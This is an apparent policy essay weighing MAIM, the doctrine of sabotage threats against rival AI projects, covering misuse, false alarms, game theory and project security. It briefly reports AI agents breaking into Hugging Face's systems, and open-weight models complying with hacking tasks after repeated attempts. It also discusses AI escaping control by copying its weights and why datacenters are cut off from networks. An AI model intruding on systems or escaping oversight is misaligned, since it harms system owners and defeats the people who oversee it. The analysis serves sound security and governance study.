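All of these estimates concern *ℓ*, the lag that exists without deterrence. Deterrence adds *D*, which may be close to zero for the skills terrorists are most likely to want, because MAIM is meant to deter recursion and bids for dominance, and AI can become dangerous in a terrorist's hands well before either. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models already outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry and at troubleshooting laboratory work. These skills fall some way short of making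 a pathogen, but models reached them without recursion.

The same is true of hacking. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Starting from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, but many criminals could afford these attacks.

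If the threat of sabotage stopped all developers just short of recursion, open-weight developers could still catch up to that point. At the current lag, that might take less than a year. Terrorists could then use almost every skill that closed models had gained before the halt. Deterrence would still keep them from doing what only a superintelligence could do, such as designing weapons that human scientists could not. This is a real benefit, but MAIM would barely delay terrorists' access to capabilities below the red line and would not prevent it.

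Where MAIM does delay a dangerous skill, the value of the delay depends on how people use the time. If a skill became downloadable in 2028 and brought a 3 percent chance of catastrophe each year, the total risk by 2040 would be about 31 percent. A two-year delay would lower that to about 26 percent, or to about 14 percent if defenders also used the two years to halve the annual risk. AISI likewise treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, because nobody can recall a model after its weights are public.

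### A shared interest in tracking chips

States that fear sabotage have a reason to accept inspections, which would need reliable records of where AI chips are. States could use the same records to detect shipments diverted to a terrorist group or a pariah state. Chip tracking is therefore a plausible side benefit of MAIM.

But the interest would exist without MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the problem to uranium, which the United States wants Russia to guard because neither gains if it falls into uncertain hands. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the American Nunn–Lugar program helped secure its nuclear and chemical materials. The two countries cooperated against a shared danger, and Washington did not have to threaten to sabotage Russian laboratories. Sabotage threats could strengthen such an interest, but they could also make a government reluctant to tell a rival where its most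 important datacenters are.

Asking China to help stop chip smuggling is also complicated, because the United States is trying to keep many of the same chips out of China. The paper's own example of smuggling is a company in Singapore that buys chips under a valid license and secretly sends them to China. The two governments could still work together against smaller buyers, but Beijing would want to know whether the information it shared would also help Washington enforce export controls against Chinese companies.

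### Coercing a small state

A pariah state with a large datacenter is easier to threaten than a terrorist group because it has territory and facilities that can be bombed, and its rulers usually want to survive. Stronger states have attacked weapons programs in such countries, with mixed results.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route but also prompted a new, secret weapons program. The program was badly run, but within a decade Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped the program.

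The Stuxnet worm caused much less destruction in Iran, and its effect is still disputed. Ivanka Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) found the evidence of its impact inconclusive and suggested that the worm may even have benefited Iran on balance. An attack can show a surviving target which weaknesses to fix. This is a particular problem for the lower steps of MAIM's escalation ladder, since an AI developer that discovers tampering can improve its security before the next training run.

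The strikes on Iran in June 2025 did far more damage. Israel and the United States bombed several nuclear sites, and they attacked again in a war that began in February 2026. In October 2026, Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no work to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities (The Straits Times, *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites*, 2026). This is a better result for the attackers than the aftermath of Osirak, although 16 months is too short to rule out a renewed effort.

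The inspectors have also lost track of Iran's most dangerous material. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent used in weapons. Grossi has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Inspectors would normally check such a stockpile every month, but the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reported that by February 2026 they could not say where it was. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were doing.

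In November, the IAEA still could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran said inspections could not resume while the United States threatened further attacks. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that the agency also doesn't know the exact location of another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran first disclosed before the 2025 war. Iran may be using the threat as an excuse, but the attacks have left outsiders knowing less about its nuclear program.

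An AI program would be easier to stop than a nuclear program in some ways. A small state has to buy advanced chips from abroad, and a large datacenter is hard to hide. The model weights, though, would be much easier to save than a stockpile of uranium, because someone could copy them to another country before an attack. Bombing the datacenter would prevent the state from training a larger model there, but the existing model could still help its hackers or a terrorist group it supported.

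Some pariah states can also cause harm without a large AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues note that North Korea has stolen billions of dollars, including cryptocurrency, through hacking. A threat against a North Korean datacenter might limit the country's own AI research, but its hackers could still use open-weight models.

Coercion of this kind is one-sided. In MAIM, the United States and China each accept limits partly because the other is also vulnerable. A small state would have to give up its project while the great powers kept theirs. Complying would not protect it from a stronger rival's AI, so it would have more reason to conceal its work and try again. The United States and China might well stop it, but that would be little evidence of whether they could deter each other.

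### Measures that act on misuse directly

To keep track of chips, Hendrycks and colleagues would require sellers to get a license that names the buyer, and would have officials visit datacenters to check that the chips were still there. A chip could also estimate its location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, and switch off in the wrong country. These measures would make it harder to assemble a large cluster, but they would do little to stop someone from running a small model on ordinary hardware.

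Companies would protect model weights by limiting which employees can access them and watching for insiders who might leak them. The authors want security good enough to stop well-funded terrorists, but they consider protection against the best state hackers implausible and think attempting it could raise tensions under MAIM. They also think a public release of weights could be much worse than theft by a rival superpower, because a superpower is far less likely than a terrorist group to use the model for a biological attack.

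Customer checks would let companies give a verified virologist access to AI skills that they withhold from new anonymous accounts, and companies could cut off anyone who tried to get around the rules. Developers can also train models to refuse dangerous requests, scan questions and answers for signs of weapons work, and interrupt a model when they detect such work in its internal processing. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, it took tens of thousands of attempts to get past some models' safeguards.

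These protections work best together. If a customer check, refusal training, a filter and screening by DNA suppliers each independently stopped 70 percent of would-be bioterrorists, fewer than 1 in 100 would get past all four. With an open-weight model, they could avoid the customer check and remove the refusal training and the filter, leaving only the DNA screening, which 30 in 100 would get past.

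Current open-weight models are already weak at refusing misuse. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but usually complied after a few more attempts. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objection. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly did not cover open ones when The Next Web published *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

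Governments could test models for dangerous skills before release and forbid companies to publish the weights of the most dangerous ones. A broader ban would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hendrycks and colleagues favor a narrower rule against releasing models with an expert virologist's skills, which would avoid much of that harm.

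*Superintelligence Strategy* treats nonproliferation as temporary and urges governments to use the time it provides to strengthen power and water systems and stockpile protective equipment. This work is slow, and attackers can adapt much faster. A critic of open releases quoted by The Next Web points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do.

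## The view that sabotage threats create structural risk

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr think that MAIM could lead the United States and China into a war that neither wanted. The war could start just because each government reacted sensibly to what it feared the other was about to do, without a terrorist getting hold of an AI or an AI escaping. That makes the danger a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense.

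Mazarr repeats the core of their argument in his later essay. He argues that neither side could tell when its rival's AI was about to become dangerous, so each would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia," and the standoff could become "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the danger exists but attribute it to the race itself. They think an escalation ladder, regular talks and inspections would reduce the danger.

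### Attacks on poor information

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how intelligence failures can lead a government to attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence. Or American agencies might fail to notice a powerful new model design until China had already won.

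Chips and datacenters are fairly easy to watch, but Arnold thinks they are an unreliable guide to AI progress, because progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It needed far less money and hardware than leading American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. This is good evidence that governments can miss progress in algorithms, but weaker evidence that they would miss a recursion, because a recursion would need a great many chips.

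The more a government stands to lose, the less evidence it needs before it attacks. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that a rival is about to gain a strategic monopoly, *L* its loss if that happens, and *A* the cost of an attack that stops the project, including the risk of retaliation. Attacking looks worthwhile when

*pL* > *A*

For example, if *L* were 1,000 and *A* were 50, the government would attack once *p* passed 5 percent. Even if its estimates were accurate, about 19 out of 20 attacks made near that threshold would hit a project that posed no such threat.

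An escalation ladder lowers *A*, what the attacker stands to lose by attacking. If *A* were only 5 for a quiet cyberattack, the attack would look worthwhile at a probability of half a percent. Governments would make more mistakes, though each would do less damage. Mueller makes the related point, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that when an attacker has very little to lose, even a tiny chance of success may be reason enough to try.

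Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that inspections would reduce false alarms. Suppose that a rival has a 5 percent chance each year of making a real bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies would notice a real bid 90 percent of the time but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. About two in three alarms would then be false. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 1 percent, about one in six alarms would be false.

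Arnold doubts that better verification tools will arrive in time, since the AI-assisted inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for did not exist when he wrote. A month later, Hendrycks and Khoja called early work on verification promising. Until such tools are ready, governments would have to rely mostly on spies, and the risk of a mistaken attack would be highest.

### The pressure to strike first

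A sudden jump in AI capabilities would leave a government little time to check its information. It would have to choose between waiting for better information, which might make it too late to act, and attacking on information that might be wrong. Arnold describes a possible spiral in which each side expects to be attacked as soon as it seems close to superintelligence and decides to attack first, knowing that the other is thinking the same way.

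This spiral is weaker than the comparison with a nuclear crisis suggests. A nuclear first strike can destroy the missiles the other side would have fired. A maiming attack ruins a training run or a datacenter but leaves the rival's hackers and missiles able to do the same in return. Striking first would protect the attacker's project only if it also disabled the rival's means of sabotage, or if the rival depended on the damaged AI for its cyberattacks.

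A government that is behind in the race has another reason to attack, apart from any advantage in striking first. It may be content for both sides to lose their projects, since its rival would lose the more advanced one. Mueller compares this to giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen. A threat to respond in kind would then do little to deter such a government.

Such a motive can exist without MAIM. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI who wrote another chapter of the volume, warns that a state that thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to fail may feel compelled to strike first. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that the race itself is dangerous. Mueller also says that China might not want to attack at all. It could let American companies reach human-level AI first, then copy their work and try to use it better, in which case sabotaging them would be counterproductive.

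### Punishing a state that complies

False alarms can also weaken deterrence. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling to explain that a threat has to come with a credible assurance that the other side will escape punishment if it complies. That assurance is hard to give when nobody can define reliable signs that a project has become dangerous.

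In the earlier racing example, a monopoly was worth 100, the status quo 20 and a maimed project minus 10. If sabotage stops three racing projects in four, racing is worth 17.5, and the government prefers the status quo. Now let *f* be the chance that a rival mistakenly maims its AI program even though it has stayed within the limits. Holding back is then worth

20(1 − *f*) − 10*f* = 20 − 30*f*

When *f* is above about 8 percent, the government does better by racing, so a fairly modest risk of mistaken attacks can undo the threat's intended effect.

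Hendrycks and Khoja's proposals address this directly. A government would learn from talks about red lines what it could safely do, and inspections would let it prove that it had done no more. But a vague red line, which they consider useful in some circumstances, would increase *f*. It might discourage a government from going near the limit, as they hope, or convince it that caution would not keep it safe.

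### Reasons to hide

A state that expects sabotage has a reason to conceal its progress. Arnold expects secrecy, aggressive counterespionage and perhaps disinformation. China might rationally try to avoid an attack by spreading false reports that its AI was less advanced than it was. This would make American intelligence less reliable, and Washington would be more alarmed if it discovered the deception.

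Even without MAIM, laboratories would keep many secrets to protect valuable research from theft. The threat of sabotage gives them more reason to hide where their computers are and how close they are to a recursion. It also makes spying harder to tolerate. As Arnold points out, a spy who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to catch up.

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that if the United States refused to accept MAIM, it might promise massive retaliation for any maiming attack, fortify its AI projects and make it hard for China to judge how advanced they were. Threats meant to keep projects visible could therefore lead a state to hide them. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination on red lines and escalation.

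Publicity can mislead a rival too. Mueller urges the leader in the race to avoid overselling the military power of advanced AI, but notes that American companies have strong reasons to oversell it because doing so attracts investment. A foreign government that believes these exaggerated claims and cannot inspect the companies' laboratories could easily imagine a project more dangerous than the real one.

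The two sides also disagree about whether protecting AI projects threatens rivals. According to Kreps and colleagues, Mueller thinks most protective measures should not make rivals feel insecure, because they add little offensive power. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see heavy fortification as a drastic escalation. Under MAIM they probably would, because each country's security would depend on being able to sabotage its rivals' projects, and heavy fortification could take that ability away.

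This is one of the clearest ways a sabotage regime could make a race more dangerous. Still, a government that already feared a monopoly would be uneasy about an impregnable superintelligence project, whatever its official doctrine. MAIM would make it uneasy about more modest defenses too, unless the two sides agreed on how much protection was acceptable. They would need to allow enough to keep terrorists out, but not so much that they couldn't sabotage each other's projects.

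### Accidents and wrong culprits

James Fearon, another contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, notes that a military that fears hackers cannot tell whether an enemy caused a malfunction or it was the military's own fault. He thinks this uncertainty could help keep the peace a little if both sides shared it equally, because neither could be confident that its own operation would work.

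Fearon's argument applies best to a planned invasion, which needs many systems to work together. It is less reassuring when a training run fails and the developer suspects sabotage. The developer's government may feel it has to respond, perhaps with a small cyberattack, even if it is unsure of its own weapons. If the original failure was only a software bug, that response would be the first real attack.

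Even a genuine attack may be hard to trace. Wildeford and Delaney point out that an advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, and that a swarm of autonomous AI systems might have no clear operator to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage may deter even if the victim can't identify the attacker, but the victim might still retaliate against the wrong country. For instance, Russia might sabotage an American project and let China take the blame.

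A government can also correctly identify who attacked it but misunderstand why. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that attacks on AI used by armed forces or critical infrastructure could undermine strategic stability, and that AI governance proposals rarely address this danger. If the same datacenter trained new models and ran a military's planning software, an attack meant to stop the training might look like the start of a war.

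Hendrycks and colleagues would separate dangerous projects from ordinary services and, as Arnold notes, put datacenters in rural areas so that an attack, even a mistaken one, would kill fewer people. These measures would also make the attacker's purpose clearer. But governments would have to build this way before a crisis, and companies would have to accept the cost.

Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. Leaders choose to fight, and they usually avoid wars they know will be very destructive. This is a reason to doubt that one unexplained failure would lead directly to a major war. He worries more about small, deniable attacks, because they look easy and safe, and a limited conflict can grow into a large one. Such attacks make up the lower steps of MAIM's escalation ladder.

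### AI agents and the US–China channel

Intrusions can now happen without anyone ordering them, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If similar agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to decide whether the break-in was an accident or the start of a maiming attack, and Washington might not know either.

Yang and Zhang make a similar argument about the two countries in their opinion article *防止一场人工智能世界大战* ("Preventing an AI World War"). They think repeated dealings might encourage restraint, but when neither government can tell whether harm was deliberate, the uncertainty could also provoke retaliation or provide cover for an intentional attack.

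These accidents come from building and testing AI agents, so they would happen without MAIM. But sabotage threats could make it harder to convince a rival that an intrusion was an accident. Suppose that agents accidentally cause ten serious intrusions a year, and governments deliberately carry out one more and call it an accident. That explanation would be true in 10 of 11 cases. If a standoff led governments to carry out ten a year, it would be true in only half, and an honest government would find it much harder to be believed.

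In September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Each side could use such a channel to quickly tell the other that an intrusion was unintended and ask for help stopping it, which is the kind of communication Hendrycks and Khoja want. But these messages would be only as reliable as the sender's knowledge, and proving that an intrusion was an accident might require records that a company would rather not show to a rival government.

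The effect of such arrangements is difficult to measure, as an earlier agreement shows. In 2015 President Obama and President Xi agreed that their governments would not knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial gain. They also agreed to share information and help with each other's investigations. Yang and Zhang report that attacks traceable to groups in China then fell sharply. However, the decline had begun before the agreement, and it may have reflected changes inside China's military and hacking agencies. The agreement also dealt with commercial theft, which a government can stop without giving up a means of defense.

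### Whether mutual sabotage has a stable equilibrium

In game theory, an equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. The outcome can still be bad for both. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, although both would be better off if they cooperated.

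This table illustrates such a game with invented values. The first number in each cell is the value to country A and the second is the value to country B.

| | B holds back | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 3, 12 |
| A sabotages | 12, 3 | 5, 5 |

If B holds back, A gets 12 by sabotaging and 10 by holding back. If B sabotages, A gets 5 by sabotaging and 3 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both sabotage and each gets 5, instead of the 10 they would each get if both held back. Root's result is therefore good support for the forecast that states will sabotage each other by default, and for the fear that this will leave them worse off. It does not show that an agreed system of red lines and inspections would fail, because such a system would change the payoffs.

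The prize for winning a race to superintelligence may be practically unlimited. If winning is worth an infinite amount, any chance of success outweighs any punishment, so each state's best choice is to race whatever the other does. Both states racing is then an equilibrium, so the objection should be that this equilibrium is dangerous, not that none exists.

Assuming an infinite prize also leads to the implausible conclusion that no deterrent could work, because a state would race even if the attempt were almost certain to bring nuclear destruction. If losing control of the AI counts as an infinite loss, the calculation has no answer, because an infinite gain and an infinite loss cannot be added. With a finite prize, the earlier racing calculation applies again.

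Restraint can be possible if the countries play the game repeatedly. Suppose both hold back until one sabotages the other, after which both use sabotage in every round. With the values in the table, restraint is worthwhile for each country if each round has at least a 29 percent chance of being followed by another. But this requires the victim to notice the sabotage. Covert attacks weaken restraint, so attribution matters for keeping the peace even if MAIM can stop a project without attribution.

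Root nevertheless finds that adding repeated play, new "wonder weapons" or the possibility of preemptive strikes to his model strengthens competitive incentives and makes the situation less stable. The result for repeated play is plausible if one breakthrough could end the contest for good, since a country has little reason to protect a relationship that may soon be over. His last model adds the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation, which endanger both countries and can create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

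### Comparing the same race with and without threats

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with an unmanaged race. They note that intelligence agencies and military hackers already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, so the means of sabotage will exist with or without MAIM. Mazarr compares MAIM with his own plan for mutual restraint and resilience. MAIM could well be safer than an unmanaged race but more dangerous than Mazarr's plan.

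A fairer test would compare three scenarios with the same race, weapons and quality of intelligence. In the first, governments would say that they might sabotage a recursion. In the second, they would make no such threat, although they could still attack. The third would add inspections and an agreed escalation ladder, to show whether any improvement came from the threat or from the cooperation.

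Suppose that, without declared threats, there is a 10 percent chance over a decade that a bid for dominance leads to war and a 5 percent chance that a false alarm does. If threats cut the first figure to 4 percent but raised the second to 12 percent, the total would rise from about 15 to 16 percent. If inspections then brought the chance of war from a false alarm back to 5 percent, the total would fall to about 9 percent. In this example, threats alone would increase the risk of war, as Rehman and his colleagues argue, but threats with inspections would reduce it, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue.

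The length of the standoff also affects the risk. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to human-level AI, and that a faster, more transparent race could be safer. A standoff under MAIM would prolong that period. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it encourages developers to neglect safety and security. If he is right, a slower, tenser standoff could still be better.

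Nobody can run the same real-world AI race both with and without sabotage threats, but war games could provide some evidence. RAND ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times, with the same scenario and different participants. The scenario began with a massive cyberattack that the American government was struggling to trace, and participants had to advise the president on a response. An experiment could use a similar scenario and tell only half of the groups that the United States and China had threatened to sabotage each other's AI. Researchers could then compare the two halves on how often they attacked, whom they blamed and how much they tried to hide.

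Four games would be far too few. If the threat raised the share of groups that attacked from 20 to 40 percent, researchers would need about 80 games of each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Players also know that nobody will die, so they may attack more readily than real officials would. The difference in attacks between the two versions would therefore be more informative than the number of attacks in either.

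## Whether one threat can serve several aims

Economists have a rule that a government generally needs as many independent policy instruments, such as tax rates, as it has independent targets, such as full employment. If it has one tax rate and wants both full employment and a balanced budget, the rate that achieves full employment will usually not balance the budget. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen derived the rule in the early 1950s by comparing the number of equations describing the economy with the number of unknowns. After eliminating the economic variables for which the government has no target, there is one equation for each target and one unknown for each instrument.

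By this rule, one sabotage threat should not be able to deal with monopoly, loss of control and misuse all together. Hendrycks and colleagues expect less of it, since they assign deterrence to only two of the six threats they list. The escalation ladder gives a state many ways to carry out its sabotage threat, but nearly all of them delay or stop a project, so they are closer to one instrument than to several.

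The rule is less strict when two targets share a cause, because an instrument that acts on the cause can improve both. It is also less strict when the targets are limits rather than exact figures. A government that only wants unemployment below 5 percent and inflation below 3 percent may find a range of interest rates that satisfies both. Most aims in AI security are limits, because governments want to keep the chance of a disaster low.

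### Recursion as a shared cause

The same recursion can lead to either a monopoly or a loss of control. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50 percent chance that some state starts a recursion and a 40 percent chance that it then loses control. Assume also that a recursion under control always brings a monopoly. The chance of a loss of control is then 20 percent, and the chance of a monopoly is 30 percent. If sabotage threats cut the chance of a recursion to 10 percent, these chances fall to 4 and 6 percent.

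Safer methods, by contrast, make a loss of control less likely but a monopoly more likely. If a recursion stays just as likely but better safeguards cut its chance of ending in a loss of control from 40 to 10 percent, the overall chance of a loss of control falls to 5 percent and the chance of a monopoly rises to 45 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja's fallback argument is that sabotage threats could at least push a determined state toward safer ways of building superintelligence. In this case the threat would serve one aim at the expense of the other, though the trade may well be worth making, since people can recover from a monopoly more easily than from extinction.

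The risks also only partly share a cause. A country can grow dominant over decades without a recursion, and people can lose control by gradually handing decisions to AI. If such routes add 10 percentage points to the chance of losing control, the threats in the example reduce it from 30 percent to 14 percent, not to 4 percent. Terrorism has even less to do with recursion, because many of the AI skills a terrorist would want come before a recursion.

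### Which fear carries the threat

A threat that serves two aims may still depend on only one of them. Suppose that a project will succeed unless another state sabotages it, and that sabotage always works but costs the saboteur 30. If the developer loses control, any bystander state loses 100. If the developer keeps control, an adversary loses 60 and an ally loses 5. With *q* as the chance of losing control, the expected harm from leaving the project alone is

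adversary: 100*q* + 60(1 − *q*) = 60 + 40*q*

ally: 100*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 + 95*q*

The adversary expects to lose at least 60 if it does not attack, twice what it would lose by carrying out sabotage, so it attacks whatever the probability *q* of losing control. The ally attacks only if *q* is above 25/95, or about 26 percent.

Between adversaries, fear of a monopoly is enough to motivate a threat of sabotage. Delaney reaches a similar position by treating a misaligned American superintelligence as equally bad for China as an American monopoly, since either the system or the American government could disempower China.

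Fear of losing control matters more when the saboteur would suffer large losses from acting. If the adversary would lose 70 by carrying out sabotage, it would act only when *q* was above 25 percent. Allies would also need a higher *q* if sabotage were unreliable. If an ally would lose 30 by attacking and the attack worked only half the time, it would need *q* to be above about 58 percent. Allies would probably first try something less damaging to themselves, such as a diplomatic protest or a refusal to sell chipmaking equipment. If an ally would lose 10 by refusing and the refusal was sure to work, it would refuse once *q* passed about 5 percent.

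These figures suggest that better relations between rivals would remove the motive for sabotage faster than they would remove the danger, which is a problem for anyone who values MAIM mainly as a safety measure. If two rivals settled their differences and agreed to share the benefits, each would be in the ally's position in the example. Neither would then sabotage a project with a 20 percent chance of escaping control, although both would have done so as enemies.

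Fear of disaster does little to restrain the developer by itself. In the race modeled in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the size of a shared disaster has no effect on when a state chooses to deploy its AI, because the state faces the same disaster if it waits and its rival goes ahead. A simplified version shows why. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the damage from a loss of control and *I* the cost of racing. Assume that a state that races wins, that one that waits loses and gets nothing, and that either side's project has the same chance *q* of escaping control. Then

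racing: (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* − *I*

waiting: −*qD*

The term *qD* appears on both lines, so it cancels. With *W* at 100, *I* at 10 and *q* at 20 percent, racing beats waiting by 70 whether *D* is 1,000 or a million.

If sabotage threats also hold the rival back, waiting no longer exposes the state to the rival's disaster. With *D* at 1,000, racing is worth minus 130. A standoff with even a small positive value is better, and its advantage grows with *D*. So although fear of a monopoly may make the threat believable, the threat lets each side's fear of losing control influence its own decisions somewhat. This is the best reason to think the two aims support each other, but it holds only if both sides are restrained and both believe the danger is real.

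### Six cases

The threat is useful only if someone is willing to carry it out and doing so would reduce the harm. Six cases show how often one of these conditions holds without the other.

| Case | Would another state carry out the threat? | Would sabotage help? |
|---|---|---|
| A careful bid for monopoly | Probably, if it is an adversary | Yes, if it closes the gap |
| A reckless bid for monopoly | Probably, and allies may have reason to join | Yes, against both dangers, if it comes early |
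| An unsafe project run jointly by the great powers | Probably not | Yes, if it comes early |
| A terrorist with an open-weight model | No, since there is no project to threaten | No |
| An AI already copied elsewhere | Possibly | Very little |
| A seizure of power at home | Probably not | Doubtful |

MAIM suits the reckless bid best. The careful bid is harder to judge, because sabotage can replace one danger with another. Suppose a careful project has a 5 percent chance of losing control, and the rival that sabotages it later starts its own project with a 30 percent chance. The attack would prevent the first state's monopoly but make a loss of control six times as likely. The threat of sabotage therefore has to restrain the saboteur too, or stopping a rival could do more harm than letting it finish.

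The governments best able to sabotage the joint project are the ones running it. A third country, such as Russia, might still fear the result as much as an adversary would, but sabotaging the project would mean attacking two superpowers at once. If that raised its loss from attacking to 90, up from 30, it would act only when *q* was above 75 percent. A joint project therefore needs a way for its own members to stop it.

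An AI that has copied itself presents the opposite problem, because governments might be desperate to act but would have to find every copy. If they had a 95 percent chance of eliminating each of 50 copies, and each attempt were independent, they would have about an 8 percent chance of eliminating all of them. Bombing a neutral country's datacenter could also start a second crisis.

Foreign governments would probably have too little at stake to stop someone from seizing power with AI in another country, and an attack might not help much. The ruler could already have given the AI to the police and army, and a foreign strike would provide a strong pretext for emergency powers.

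### How secure an AI project should be

The aims conflict most directly over security. A developer that could keep out every thief could keep out most saboteurs too, because a hacker who can copy a model's weights can often alter them. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues recommend protection against terrorists but not against superpowers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* likewise describes a need for security strong enough to stop non-state thieves but weak enough for rival countries to see each other's progress and sabotage it.

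Tinbergen's rule allows one threat to serve both aims in principle, since each aim only sets a limit. Suppose attackers' skill runs from 0 to 100, with a terrorist group at 40 and a great power at 80. Any level of security between 40 and 80 stops the terrorists and lets the great power in. But Hendrycks and colleagues also count small pariah states as rogue actors, and North Korea's hackers are much better than most terrorists. If they score 70, the usable range shrinks to between 70 and 80. A developer that could judge its own security only to within 10 points could not be sure it was within that range, and better AI hacking tools could eliminate the range.

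Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not pursue "cybersecurity level 5," the highest level of protection for AI systems, which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Without that protection, rivals could watch each other more easily and cyberattacks would be more likely to work, so a worried government would have less need to use missiles.

The advice makes misuse more likely even if no terrorist steals the model directly from its developer. A theft by a great power can help to prevent a monopoly, but it also leaves that power with its own copy to guard. If each of two governments has a 5 percent chance a year of losing the weights to terrorists, the chance that at least one does is almost 10 percent.

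Developers could reduce the conflict by protecting model weights from theft while leaving the project open to disruption. For example, a limit on how much data can leave a datacenter makes a large model hard to steal, but a rival may still be able to cut a power line the datacenter depends on. Protecting the weights would also prevent some of the least visible kinds of sabotage, because tampering with training data or weights usually requires much the same inside access as theft. A saboteur without that access would have to begin with something more visible.

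Measures to control the AI can cause the same difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues want a datacenter running a recursion to be cut off from outside networks so that the AI cannot get out, but this also makes it harder for foreign hackers to get in. A government that saw its rival disconnect a huge datacenter might not know whether to welcome the precaution or worry about losing access.

### Hardening, secrecy and inspection

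Hardened datacenters would be safer from terrorists and less tempting to attack hastily, but they would also protect a bid for monopoly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited defenses that might have undermined nuclear deterrence. It suggests that countries could likewise agree not to put datacenters in bunkers or on submarines. The comparison is helpful, but missile defenses had few other uses, whereas a company may have good commercial reasons to protect its computers.

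Secrecy keeps research methods away from rogue actors, who might need only a few good ideas to make better use of their chips. It also hides the start of a recursion from other governments and from legislators who might object to how their own leaders plan to use it. The agreements against secrecy that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favors would help reveal a recursion, but they would not help keep methods from rogue actors unless inspectors could check a project without learning how it worked.

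The Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly reconnaissance planes over each other's territory, is a precedent for inspections. Similar flights could find datacenters. Visits on the ground would show more, including the best places to attack. The two sides might welcome this information in a stable standoff, because each wants the other to remain vulnerable, but in a crisis it would make a surprise attack easier.

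The slowdown that MAIM is supposed to bring has a drawback, because if the leaders stop just short of a recursion, other developers have time to reach the same point. If each developer there has a 1 percent chance a year of secretly going further, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 2 percent with two developers and nearly 10 percent with ten. A long pause would therefore leave governments with more projects to watch, even as it gives researchers more time to make AI safe.

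Delaney's advice depends partly on whether one supports MAIM. He thinks its supporters should want datacenters in remote places and military plans for halting a rival's AI, while supporters of an American race should want hardened sites, training spread across several locations and a promise of severe retaliation. He thinks research on verification, research on alignment and closer government monitoring of AI development at home make sense to both groups, and none of these measures relies on sabotage.

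### Joint off-switches

Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which would replace an attack with a shutdown. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks for a palatable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers."

Companies already sell a much smaller kind of switch. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Salesforce's MuleSoft developed Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials an AI agent needs to do its work. An operator can halt one request, one agent or a whole company's account. But Salesforce's customers use it on their own agents and can choose not to, whereas deterrence requires a switch that a rival can use even when the owner objects.

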